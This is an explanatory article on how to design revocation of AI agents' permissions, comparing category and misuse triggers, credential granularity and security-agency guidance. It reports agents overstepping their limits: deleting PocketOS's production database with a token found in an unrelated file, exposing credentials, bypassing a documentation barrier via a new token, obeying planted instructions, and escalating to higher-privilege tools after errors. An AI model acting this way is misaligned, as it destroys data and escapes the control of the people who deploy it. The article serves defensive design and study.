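# Withdrawing an AI agent's permissions: by category of failure or by specific misuse

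## What is decided when an agent loses a permission

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal on someone's behalf by choosing and carrying out actions with little human supervision. Whoever deploys an agent gives it permissions, for instance to read files, run commands, send messages, spend money or drive on a public road. When the agent fails, they can take permissions back, which security engineers call revocation. They must decide whether to revoke every permission connected with that kind of failure or only the one the agent misused. They lose a mostly useful agent if they revoke too much, and risk another failure if they revoke too little.

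### How an agent acts

Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of model that also runs chatbots. On its own, the model only produces text. To act, it also needs tools, outside data, memory, planning workflows and the privileges to use them, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote with partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

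When an agent acts, the surrounding software typically gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model requests one of them, such as a database search for a certain account. The software sends the request to the database with a credential, which is a token, key or certificate showing that the agent holds the permission. The database checks the credential and either runs the search or refuses. The software returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual setup, in which the Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and OAuth, an older standard for issuing authorisation tokens, supplies the credentials.

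A permission is what an agent is technically able and allowed to do to a given resource. A grant is the act or record that gives the agent a set of permissions, with any limits of time, task or place. Security engineers have long held that a grant should contain only what the task requires (the principle of least privilege), but it is hard to know in advance what an agent's task will require. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that the user typically states a goal and the agent chooses the operations. Two ways of reaching the same goal can use different resources, so permission for one might not cover the other.

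The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed an example from ABC News in which an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted timeframe and removed another customer from a waiting list. This achieved what the user wanted, but the user had not explicitly approved the method, and the agent could not undo what it had done.

### A maintenance agent and its mistake

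In an invented example, a company runs an agent that maintains its software. The agent has five permissions. It may read the company's code, write to a working branch (a separate copy of the code where changes wait for review), deploy to production (put new code into the live service), query the customer database, and send email. While tracing a fault, the agent queries the database for the affected customers and emails their records to a wrong address outside the company.

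At first nobody knows why. The agent may have picked the wrong entry from an address book, which is a problem with its use of email. A document it read may have contained a planted instruction to send the records there, an attack known as prompt injection. Such instructions could direct its use of any of the five permissions. Or the agent may not reliably understand who is allowed to see customer data, which would cause problems wherever it handles data.

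Real incidents follow a similar pattern. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* relays an account from the security vendor NordLayer, in which an engineer told a coding assistant to examine some proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords and credentials for other systems. The assistant read the entire file in 10 sessions over three weeks, sending the contents to an external AI service each time. When it worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs share, often including passwords) and exposed more credentials. The account comes from a single vendor with a commercial interest in the subject. Even so, in this account, a rule against opening that particular file would not have prevented the later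 exposure.

### Blocking, withdrawing and shutting down

The company in the example can try to prevent a repeat in several ways, which are easy to confuse. The mildest is to block a single action. A check between the agent and the mail service inspects each message and refuses any that break a rule. The agent keeps its permission to send email and can try again with different wording or by a different route. In a second NordLayer incident, a company's official connection appeared to keep an AI assistant out of the internal documentation. An employee asked whether a new access token might offer another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked.

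Withdrawing a permission goes further. The mail service stops accepting the agent's credential for that operation, so every message fails, harmless ones included.

Shutting the agent down differs from withdrawing its permissions because it stops the program but leaves the permissions in place. Anyone who restarts the program with its old credentials restores the agent with the same permissions. As Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, the end of a process proves only that one process ended, and work the agent has already handed to a queue, a timer or another agent may continue. Similarly, an acknowledgement of a request to cancel a task shows only that the receiving system accepted or attempted the cancellation. Even after a token is revoked, credentials the agent derived from it earlier may still work, and requests a service has already accepted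 may still take effect.

None of these measures can undo a past failure. Zhou and Zhang note that revocation cannot recall information that has already reached a recipient. Changing the agent's permissions will not recover the leaked customer records and can only affect future failures.

### Two ways to write the rule

The company could improvise after each incident or write a revocation condition beforehand. A revocation condition is a rule that specifies which event, on what evidence, removes which permissions. It has two basic designs.

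A category trigger responds to any failure of a broad kind, such as any unauthorised disclosure of data. That would include emailing customer records to an outside address, putting them in a public code repository, or leaving a password in a log that outsiders can read. A misuse trigger responds only to a particular described act. If that act is emailing customer records to an outside address, the trigger would not cover the repository or the log. A category trigger is more likely to withdraw permissions that would have done more good than harm (overbreadth), while a misuse trigger is more likely to leave in place permissions that do more harm than good (underinclusion).

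The wording of official advice leans towards withdrawing permissions by category of failure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "trigger-action protocols" that automatically restrict an agent's permissions "when unexpected behaviour emerges", which is a very broad category. But the recommendation does not specify which permissions to restrict, and elsewhere the same guidance favours graceful degradation, in which an agent keeps part of its function when other parts fail. The guidance therefore seems to allow a broad trigger to have a modest consequence.

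### Trigger, scope and population

"Broad" and "narrow" can describe at least three separate choices in a withdrawal policy. The first is the trigger, or how wide a range of conduct leads to withdrawal. The second is the scope, or whether the agent loses one permission, a group of them or all. The third is the population, or which agents lose them. Because each choice can be broad or narrow, the first two alone give four combinations.

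| | Narrow scope | Broad scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse trigger:** emailing customer records to an outside address | The agent loses outside email and keeps everything else | The agent loses all five permissions after that one act |
| **Category trigger:** any unauthorised disclosure of data | The agent loses only the permission through which the data left, whichever that was | The agent loses all five permissions after a disclosure by any route |

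People overlook the top right cell, which combines a narrow trigger with the most severe consequence available. A company may regard one precisely described act as so grave that a single instance ends the agent's work. The bottom left cell is the opposite, a rule that covers nearly every leak and has a mild consequence for each.

Population varies independently of both, and commercial systems already offer it as a separate control. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes the options in Entra, the company's identity management service. An administrator can disable a single agent's identity or a blueprint, the template from which an organisation creates agents of one type. Microsoft states that disabling a blueprint prevents all agents created from it from authenticating. A policy across the whole organisation can refuse tokens to every agent identity at once. These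 measures reach different numbers of agents, but their scope is nearly the same because every affected agent loses the use of its identity. An administrator can also target a single permission across a group. Permissions granted to a blueprint pass to all its agents, so removing one such grant should take that permission away from all of them. Permanence is a separate setting too. Microsoft explains that disabling leaves the identities on file, whereas deleting a blueprint also deletes its agents, and the deletion becomes irreversible after 30 days.

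Which agents should lose the permission depends on where the fault lies. If one running copy of the maintenance agent had a corrupted memory, the others are probably fine. If the underlying model follows planted instructions, every copy is suspect. A blueprint is a poor match for the second case because it groups agents by type, and agents of different types may run the same model.

Agents can also pass tasks and permissions to other agents, which complicates revocation further. Suppose the maintenance agent shares a helper with the billing department. Zhu and Wang show that, in a case like this, removing the helper destroys valid work that somebody else authorised, while leaving it alone may let the withdrawn authority keep operating through it. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for revoking permissions among agents that work across organisations, requires a revocation to name the exact delegation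 it withdraws. An agent that still has another valid source of authority must stay active, and one that has lost every source must be deactivated. These requirements support precision about scope and population, but have no bearing on how broad the trigger should be.

Computer scientists were dividing revocation into separate choices well before anyone worried about AI agents. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (2014) summarises a classification by Hagström and colleagues with three dimensions:

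- Propagation is whether a revocation affects only the direct recipient or also everyone whom that recipient authorised.
- Dominance is whether the recipient keeps permissions that came from other grantors, where those grantors themselves depend on the revoker.
- Resilience is the difference between removing a permission and overlaying it with a prohibition that makes it inactive.

All three concern the consequence and don't describe the event that triggers the revocation. An agent's owner has to specify that event in advance if the response is to be automatic.

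### Three responses to the leaked records

Back to the maintenance agent, which has sent customer records to a stranger. Consider three things the company might do.

One option is to bar outside email that contains customer data. The agent would remain nearly as useful, since it could still write to suppliers, query the database and ship repairs. The bar would stop a repeat of the same act, provided that the check correctly detects customer data. It would not stop the agent from copying records into code on the working branch, deploying a page that displays them, or emailing them to a colleague who should not see them. The bar may also be harder to build than it sounds. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person, and a system that then issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service correctly validates that credential but cannot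 enforce the limits on recipient and content. Somebody has to add those limits to the service's own checks or enforce them before the request arrives.

The company could also withdraw database and email access together. The agent could then neither fetch new records nor email anyone, so it would no longer have the combination of permissions that caused the harm. It could still read code, write to its branch and deploy, but it could not examine faults that appear only in real customer data, or email an engineer when a deployment goes wrong. Some risk would remain, because records the agent fetched earlier may still be in its memory or working files. The live service also presumably has its own access to the database, and an agent that can deploy code to that service may be able to use that access indirectly.

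The last option is to withdraw everything. Once the company has dealt with any work in progress, the agent can do nothing more under its old grant, and the back door is closed. Employees must then do all the maintenance themselves, including urgent security repairs, and the company loses the agent's code reading, which had never caused any trouble. If the withdrawal applies to only one copy of the agent, an identical agent on the next project would keep all five permissions and whatever flaw caused the leak.

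The two designs rest on different assumptions about what a failure is evidence of. The best case for the misuse trigger is that one bad email is evidence about one kind of act. A rule that describes the act precisely gives engineers something definite to check for, and the company does not lose a useful agent because somebody sent an already public price list to the wrong person. Withdrawing too much can also backfire. Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities may push teams to build agents on generic application identities, which are harder to see and to tell apart from other software. The best case for the category trigger is that the email is evidence about the agent. If the agent misjudged who may see customer records, it will make the same mistake in every channel it can use, and the next leak may well happen in a way that no rule describes. Vakaris Noreika, the NordLayer expert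 whom TechRadar quotes, says that security controls "only ever cover the cases someone foresaw". Whoever writes a category trigger has to foresee only the kind of harm, not how it will happen.

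## Granting permissions in units that can be withdrawn separately

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the principle of least privilege its standard form: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. They mainly wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They also pointed out that if fewer programs hold a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check when someone misuses it.

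The principle also matters for withdrawal, because anyone who grants permissions as a bundle may have to withdraw them all to remove one. The company in the example can bar its maintenance agent from outside email without affecting its other permissions only if outside email can be switched off separately.

### Why agents strain least privilege

The owner of a payroll program can say in advance which permissions it needs, because its programmers wrote down every step it can take. An agent chooses its own steps, and Zhou and Zhang note that its plan is often incomplete when it receives its permissions. The maintenance agent may start with a slow web page, find nothing wrong in the code, and only then learn that the fault affects customers with one kind of account, which means it needs the database. A grant has to allow for discoveries like this one and still limit what the agent can do with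 them.

It can also be unclear whose permissions should count. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that the user who makes a request, the agent that picks an action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the call may all be different. Suppose a junior employee who isn't allowed to read customer records asks the maintenance agent to look one up. The agent's credential works even though the employee's would not. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The paper therefore recommends checking who asked, and for what task, at every tool call instead of giving one broad approval at the start.

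Owners tend to grant too many permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a Microsoft analysis in which identities across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% of them over-privileged. These figures describe cloud accounts and workflows in general, but agents now run on the same systems. Owners could instead grant little and have the agent ask for more, but then someone has to review the requests, and Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of them. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness, but it does suggest that people readily widen a narrow grant when it gets in the way.

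### What one credential covers

If one credential covers both reading and writing, revoking it ends both. Some services let an administrator narrow a credential instead, but only by removing permissions that the service defines separately.

| How the company issued the five permissions | What it must revoke to stop outside email | What else the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| One key for everything | The key | Code, deployment, the database and email to colleagues |
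| One credential for each permission | The mail credential | Email to colleagues |
| Separate mail credentials for colleagues and outsiders | The credential for outsiders | Nothing |

Most mail services do not offer the split in the bottom row, but the company could create it by putting an intermediary between the agent and the service. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems in which the intermediary keeps the real credential and the agent never sees it. The intermediary can then refuse one kind of request while the credential stays valid for the others. But the company has to maintain the intermediary and make sure the agent has no other way to reach the mail service.

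Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give a more realistic example of a unit that is too large. A coding assistant connects to GitHub with an older kind of access token, which lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. The assistant needs just two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. With this token, its owner cannot withdraw access to a single private repository, because the token's scope covers them all.

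GitHub also issues tokens that cover only named repositories and kinds of access. In one reported attack, instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. According to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, a token limited to reading one repository would have prevented this. The same token would also stop the agent from repairing a failing build, which requires writing code.

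In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to its founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the company's hosting provider, Railway, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deletions. Within seconds, the agent had wiped the database and the backups stored with it.

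Crane was an injured party and his account may be incomplete, but if it is right, PocketOS had unknowingly put domain management and database deletion in the same unit, so it could not have withdrawn one without the other. The case also shows why an owner cannot determine an agent's permissions from a list of what the owner meant to grant. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause to happen, including through any credential it can reach. By that definition, the PocketOS agent had permission to delete the database as soon as it could open the file.

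An older case involves ordinary apps rather than AI agents. Apple gives companies certificates for signing iPhone apps and distributing them to their own employees outside the App Store. In January 2019 TechCrunch reported that Facebook had used this arrangement to distribute a research app to the public, including teenagers, and had paid users for extensive access to data on their phones. Apple revoked the certificate, and iPhones stopped running every app that depended on it. Facebook employees reportedly lost test versions of the company's main apps, as well as internal tools for transport and lunch menus. Apple restored Facebook's access within days.

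The misuse concerned one app and did not involve Facebook's internal tools, such as its lunch menu. Apple may well have intended to disable those tools too, since it stated that any developer who distributed apps to consumers in this way would lose its certificates. Still, Facebook had put the tools at risk by signing them with the same certificate as a far riskier product.

### The levels at which an owner can limit an agent

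Besides issuing separate credentials, an owner can divide a grant by limiting which tools the agent sees, when it may call them, what it may put in a call, what the call returns, and what it may pass on to a helper. Each limit lets the owner withdraw part of the permission instead of all of it.

The easiest limit is to leave a tool off the list that the software shows the model. The maintenance agent does not need email while it traces a fault, so the software can add the mail tool once there is something to report. However, the credential remains valid while the tool is hidden. An agent that can run commands might find the mail credential in a settings file, much as the PocketOS agent found its token, and contact the mail service directly.

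A check can also test whether the current task needs the call. An agent correcting a page's layout has no reason to query the customer database, so the check can block the query. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Task Shield that tests whether an action contributes to the user's task. They caution that an action can be relevant without being authorized. Emailing customer records to an outside specialist might help solve a fault, but the company might still forbid it.

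Permissions can also limit a call's arguments, which are the details the agent fills in, such as the recipient of an email or the table to search. One system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, Progent, tests the arguments of each call against written conditions. Another, ToolFence, also checks where sensitive values came from. Such a check could accept an address from the company's directory and refuse one the agent had copied from an incoming document. It would catch many planted instructions, but it would miss the accidental version of the leak, in which the agent picked the wrong entry from the directory.

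Limits on returned data take effect earlier. The database could return account numbers and error codes without names or addresses, so that a misdirected email would reveal very little. But the agent could then no longer diagnose a fault caused by, for example, an unusual character in a surname. Other systems return the full data with labels attached and restrict where labelled data may go. Zhou and Zhang note that these systems depend on accurate labels and on knowing where each piece of information came from.

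Finally, the maintenance agent may hand part of its work to a sub-agent. A sub-agent that reviews a code change only needs to read the working branch. Some credentials let their holder issue a copy with narrower permissions but never wider ones, so the maintenance agent could give the sub-agent read access to that branch alone. The company could then revoke the sub-agent's access and keep the maintenance agent running. If the two shared a credential, the company would have to revoke it for both.

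### How often agents choose the larger permission

An owner might be able to skip some of this work if the agent could be trusted to use the smallest permission that will do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this, using 544 simulated scenarios across eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Automated judges and human reviewers both checked that any of the six could complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which validates and logs the change, or write directly to the employee database, bypassing the validation and the log.

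The lower-privilege tools sometimes failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The agent then had up to five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. Yang and colleagues counted it as a failure by the agent if it used a higher-privilege tool before it had tried all the lower-privilege ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

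Errors caused much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 started with a higher-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce the behaviour. With one such method, a Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

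In a follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the same scenarios. Several models had rates similar to the original ones, but the rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 12.9%, compared with 55.9% originally. Llama often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist, so its low rate partly reflects an inability to finish the job. The exact percentages evidently depend a good deal on how researchers run the model. The original finding about the role of errors held up better. When every tool worked immediately, the two Qwen models tested this way used a higher-privilege tool in 6% to 8% of scenarios, compared with premature use in 57% to 63% when the lower-privilege tools failed first.

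The follow-up mainly tested whether labels help. The researchers added a note to each tool giving its class of privilege (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. For the larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, premature use of higher-privilege tools fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the model mostly tried the lower-privilege tools first and then moved up, even though a retry would have worked. With the labels and an explicit instruction to prefer least privilege, premature use fell to 2.9%, and the share of tasks completed without any higher-privilege tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. The model still used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios.

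Both studies were simulations with deliberately interchangeable tools, and newer models may behave differently. Even so, the results suggest a hazard in withdrawing a single permission. The agent will encounter the withdrawal as an error, and if it still holds a broader permission that can do the same job, it may well switch to that one. If the company blocks the maintenance agent's ordinary database queries but leaves it an administrator's tool that can read the same tables, it may push the agent towards the more dangerous route. Neither study tested refusals that told the agent it had lost a permission, which an agent might respect more than a lost connection. Until that is tested, the company would be safer removing the administrator's tool as well.

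### Granting by role, by task or for a limited time

Organisations have traditionally assigned permissions by role. Every engineer, and every agent that works for engineering, receives the same set. This is easy to maintain, because administrators keep one list per department, and it rarely blocks legitimate work. But the agent holds every permission the role might need, though its own job needs very few of them.

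A task-based grant instead contains the permissions the current job appears to require. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, compared the two approaches on 600 written tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task was labeled with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict these permissions from the task description, and tested it on the remaining 100.

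To compare the results, he weighted each permission by risk, with 3 points for the most dangerous, 2 for the middle group and 1 for the least. The 15 permissions comprised four, eight and three of these respectively, so an agent that held everything scored

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

Limiting each agent to its department's role removed 27.9% of those points on average, and adding the task-based predictions raised this to 84.4%. For a company that already uses roles, the more useful figure is 78.3%, the share of the remaining exposure that the predictions removed.

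The measure is generous, however, because it also counts the removal of permissions that the agent needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In 23% of the test tasks, the combined system withheld at least one necessary permission, so the agent would have had to ask for help or give up. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that a system fit for realistic use should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision (roughly, the share of granted permissions that the task needed) of at least 0.90. None of the settings he tried met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, withheld a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks but granted more unnecessary permissions.

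Noyan traced much of the remaining risk to the permissions themselves. The permission to read the database alone accounted for 34% of the risk-weighted excess, because it covered both harmless and sensitive tables. He argues that a better model would not fix this and that such permissions should next be split by the sensitivity of the data. His test of forbidden combinations also supports finer divisions. One rule removed an agent's ability to make web requests if it could also read uploaded files. When he applied such rules to whole departmental roles, without the task predictions, they reduced the risk scores of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked between 6% and 31% of their legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both of the forbidden permissions, so the agents lost one they needed because their role also included one they were not using.

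These results come from one researcher's synthetic tasks, which no agent carried out. The direction of the results is plausible, but a real company's tasks will be messier than written prompts, and an attacker may be able to influence the description from which the system predicts permissions. The system also needs more upkeep than roles do, because somebody has to label examples, and presumably has to label them again when the company adds tools or changes its policies.

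Short-lived grants limit how long a permission lasts instead of what it covers. GitHub can already issue applications tokens that expire after one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. If such a token leaks, a thief can use it for an hour at most. But an agent can email a customer list in much less than an hour, so a short life does little against fast mistakes. The agent may also lose access halfway through a long repair, and it can't get a new token if the service that issues them is down.

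An agent can regain a permission after it expires. If a token expires at noon, the agent may receive another a minute later, and task-based grants start afresh with each task. To withdraw a permission, the owner must therefore stop the issuing system from granting it again and deal with any credential that still works. Expiring tokens and task-based grants do give the owner regular chances to refuse, which a permanent key does not.

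Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a design that combines these ideas. An agent holds a small set of permissions at rest and may borrow others for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills over time. More powerful permissions cost more: reading might have a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel through which it can send information out or change something. If φ is the share of the combination that the agent has already acquired, the multiplier is

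s = 1 / (1 − φ).

With one of the three elements, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. The system refuses a request for the third. Returning a permission does not reset φ, because the agent may still remember what it read.

For the maintenance agent, the rule would work roughly like this. Once the agent has read a stranger's bug report, which is untrusted input, and queried the customer database, which holds sensitive data, it can no longer email anyone outside the company in that session, however the request arises. This would have prevented the leak, as long as the agent had read something untrusted beforehand. But the rule would also stop the agent from deploying its repair, because deployment changes the live service. To finish the job, the company would need a second session with no memory of the first. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose this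 rule but have not yet measured how much work it would block.

### What the security agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2026), announced guidance on agents that it had written with the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners. The agencies recommend granting permissions in small units and for short periods. Each agent should have its own identity, with its own keys or certificates, and the narrowest possible privileges. Developers should replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends. An agent that needs extra rights for part of a task should receive them for that part and lose them immediately afterwards. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and any delegation to another agent should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

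The agencies illustrate the danger with an invented procurement agent. To save trouble, its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. If the owner had made payment approval a separate permission, it could have withdrawn that permission at the first suspicion and let the agent keep answering suppliers' questions during the investigation.

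The guidance does not estimate how much legitimate work these measures would block, and Noyan's results suggest it could be considerable. The agencies seem willing to accept that loss. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks for now, and to prioritise reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

An organisation that follows only the most visible part of this advice, giving every agent its own identity, may still end up with units that are too large. An administrator can then stop the maintenance agent without stopping the billing agent, but withdrawing the maintenance agent's email access while letting it continue repairs also requires dividing the permissions attached to its identity.

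## Writing the revocation conditions

Once the company has divided the maintenance agent's permissions into separate units, it can write rules for withdrawing them. A complete revocation condition specifies whose conduct and which events count, how many events within what period are enough, and what evidence and degree of certainty the company needs. It also specifies who decides, what the agent loses, which other agents lose it too, how long the withdrawal lasts, and how someone can contest it. If the company leaves any of this out, someone will have to improvise it during an incident.

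### One incident written as two rules

In response to the leak of customer records, the company could write either of the rules below. Both withdraw only the permission that the agent used, so the comparison is between their triggers, not their penalties.

| Field | Misuse trigger | Category trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct | The maintenance agent and any helper working for it | The same |
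| Event | Emailing customer records to an address outside the company | Disclosing company data, by any route, to someone without authority to see it |
| Evidence | The address is external and the message contains entries that match the customer database | Logs or a credible report make a disclosure more likely than not |
| Number and period | One event | One event |
| Who decides | The mail software, automatically | The security engineer on duty, within an hour |
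| What the agent loses | Outside email | The permission through which the data left |
| Which agents lose it | Every copy of the maintenance agent | The same |
| How long | Until an engineer finds the cause, with a review after seven days | The same |
| How to contest it | The agent's owner shows that the message held no customer records | The agent's owner shows that the recipient had authority to see the data |

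Software can apply the misuse trigger on its own, because the mail service handles both the address and the message. The category trigger needs an engineer, because no log records whether a recipient had a legitimate reason to see the information. The agent may leak more data while the engineer investigates. The company could let software suspend the permission on suspicion and have the engineer confirm or lift the suspension later, but then harmless events would interrupt the agent's work more often.

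A single event triggers revocation under both rules, which seems right for customer records. For something minor, such as sending a supplier an outdated price list, the company might require three events in 30 days. The period matters as much as the number, because an agent that sends thousands of messages a month will eventually make three mistakes, however reliable it is.

A time limit works only if the software that checks credentials enforces it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that keep information from one task to the next. It warns that a cached credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse. The company should therefore record a withdrawal where the mail service will check it, not just in the agent's own notes.

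Only people, such as the agent's owner or staff in a department that relies on it, should be able to contest a withdrawal. An agent that could clear itself would control its own permissions, which the security agencies advise against.

### Trying the rules on three new events

Suppose the agent writes a help page, uses a real customer's records as the example and deploys the page to the company's public website. The category trigger applies, so the agent loses the ability to deploy. The misuse trigger alone would leave the agent with all five permissions, because it sent no email.

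Next, the agent emails a supplier a file of invented customers that engineers use for testing. The misuse trigger should not apply, since the file contains no customer records, but the outcome depends on the evidence field. A check that compares the file with the customer database will find no match. A simpler check that looks for anything resembling names and account numbers will probably block the agent's email over a harmless file. The category trigger applies as written, because the file is company data and nobody authorised the supplier to see it. The company could exempt test data, then published data, then anything else that causes problems, but each exemption narrows the rule and gives the company another list to maintain.

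Finally, the agent sends real customer records to a salesperson who has the same surname as the engineer it meant to reach. The misuse trigger does not apply, because the address is internal. The category trigger applies if the company has decided which employees may see which records, but many companies have not. If every employee may in principle look up customers, the salesperson was authorized to see the records, even though they had no reason to receive them.

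As written, the misuse trigger misses two real disclosures and the category trigger penalises one harmless message. In these examples, changing a few words in the event and evidence fields can reverse the result. Three invented events can't establish which rule is better overall, because that depends on how often each kind of event happens and how much harm it does.

### Ways of describing the event

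The misuse trigger revokes a permission when the agent commits a listed act. It is the easiest kind to automate, because software can compare each action with the list before the action takes effect. It also gives the agent's owner fair warning of which acts will lead to revocation, but it misses misuse that isn't on the list.

A rule can forbid access to part of a system, such as the database tables that hold payment details. The database can refuse any request for those tables, whatever the agent's purpose, and an attempt to open them could trigger the withdrawal of the agent's permissions. But the rule also blocks legitimate access, and it doesn't cover data that the agent properly collects elsewhere and then mishandles.

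The category trigger describes a harmful result, so the evidence comes only after the harm, perhaps weeks later when a customer complains. Whether a mistake meets the trigger also depends partly on luck. If the agent makes the same mistake in two messages and one goes to an address that no longer exists, only the other causes a disclosure, although both are equally good evidence about the agent.

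A measured threshold is simpler to apply. The company might suspend database access if the agent reads more than 200 customer records in an hour. There is little room to dispute whether that happened, but the number is only a rough substitute for what the company cares about. An agent could leak 150 records without reaching the limit, or exceed it while repairing a billing fault that affects 400 customers.

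The company could also limit the purposes for which the agent may act, for example by allowing it to query customer records only to diagnose faults. Such a rule is often closest to what an owner means, and it would cover the records sent to the salesperson, but it is the hardest of these rules to check.

### Forbidden areas and forbidden purposes

The US Supreme Court considered the difference between areas and purposes in a case about a human user. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) describes how Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, used his valid credentials to search a law enforcement database for licence plate information for personal profit. His department allowed him to use the database only for law enforcement. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to "exceed authorized access" to a computer and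 obtain information from it.

On 3 June 2021 the Court ruled by six votes to three that he had not broken this law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion held that the relevant provision covers people who obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases, but not people who obtain information otherwise available to them for a bad reason. A user with access to Folder Y does not commit this crime by taking information from it for a prohibited purpose, but might by taking information from Folder X, which the user cannot access. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry".

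The majority also worried about arbitrary results. *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*, by the law firm Akin Gump, quotes the majority's objection that, under the government's reading, guilt would depend on whether an employer had phrased its policy as a restriction on use or on access.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the three dissenters, thought permission always depends on circumstances. Someone who may enter land for one purpose trespasses by entering it for another, and he saw no reason to treat computers differently.

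The Court was interpreting a criminal statute and did not limit what employers may do about misuse. Van Buren lost his job, and a company may likewise withdraw an agent's permission because the agent used it for the wrong purpose. In practice, however, the purpose may be hard to tell from the request. The database could have blocked Van Buren from a file outside his access, but a search he ran for money and one he ran for a police investigation could have contained the same licence plate and credentials. Similarly, the maintenance agent's query for a customer's records may look the same whether the agent is tracing a fault or following an instruction that an attacker planted.

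An owner can sometimes replace a limit on purpose with a limit on which areas can be accessed. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technology can put an area off limits or whether contracts and policies can too. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employee who plays solitaire at work. Under the ruling, this would not be a crime if the employer's rule limited the computer to business use, but it might be, at least in theory, if the rule barred everyone from the games folder. The company could similarly give the maintenance agent a view of the database that contains only customers affected by an open fault, so the agent could no longer read about anyone else for any purpose.

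This would not have prevented the original leak, because a fault had affected those customers and the agent had a good reason to fetch their records. The Congressional Research Service describes the same gap for human insiders. An employee whose job includes billing can open business records to do that work and then sell them to a competitor without violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

The company could also check purposes more directly by requiring every query to include the number of an open fault report, although the agent might supply the number of an unrelated one. Or it could have a second language model compare each action with the task, much as the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code checks actions against written rules. Unlike Van Buren's department, which had no record of his motives before each search, the company usually has the agent's assignment in writing, so a reviewer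 can compare the agent's actions with it. But if the assignment is only "fix the billing page", many actions could plausibly serve it.

### Deciding again while access continues

An agent's purpose and circumstances can change after it gains access. A conventional check happens once, before access begins, and a user who passes it may continue until the session ends. Under Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu's usage control model, UCON, the system keeps checking whether access should continue. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, credits UCON with introducing continuity of authorisation, changeable attributes, obligations, and policy decisions that continue during use.

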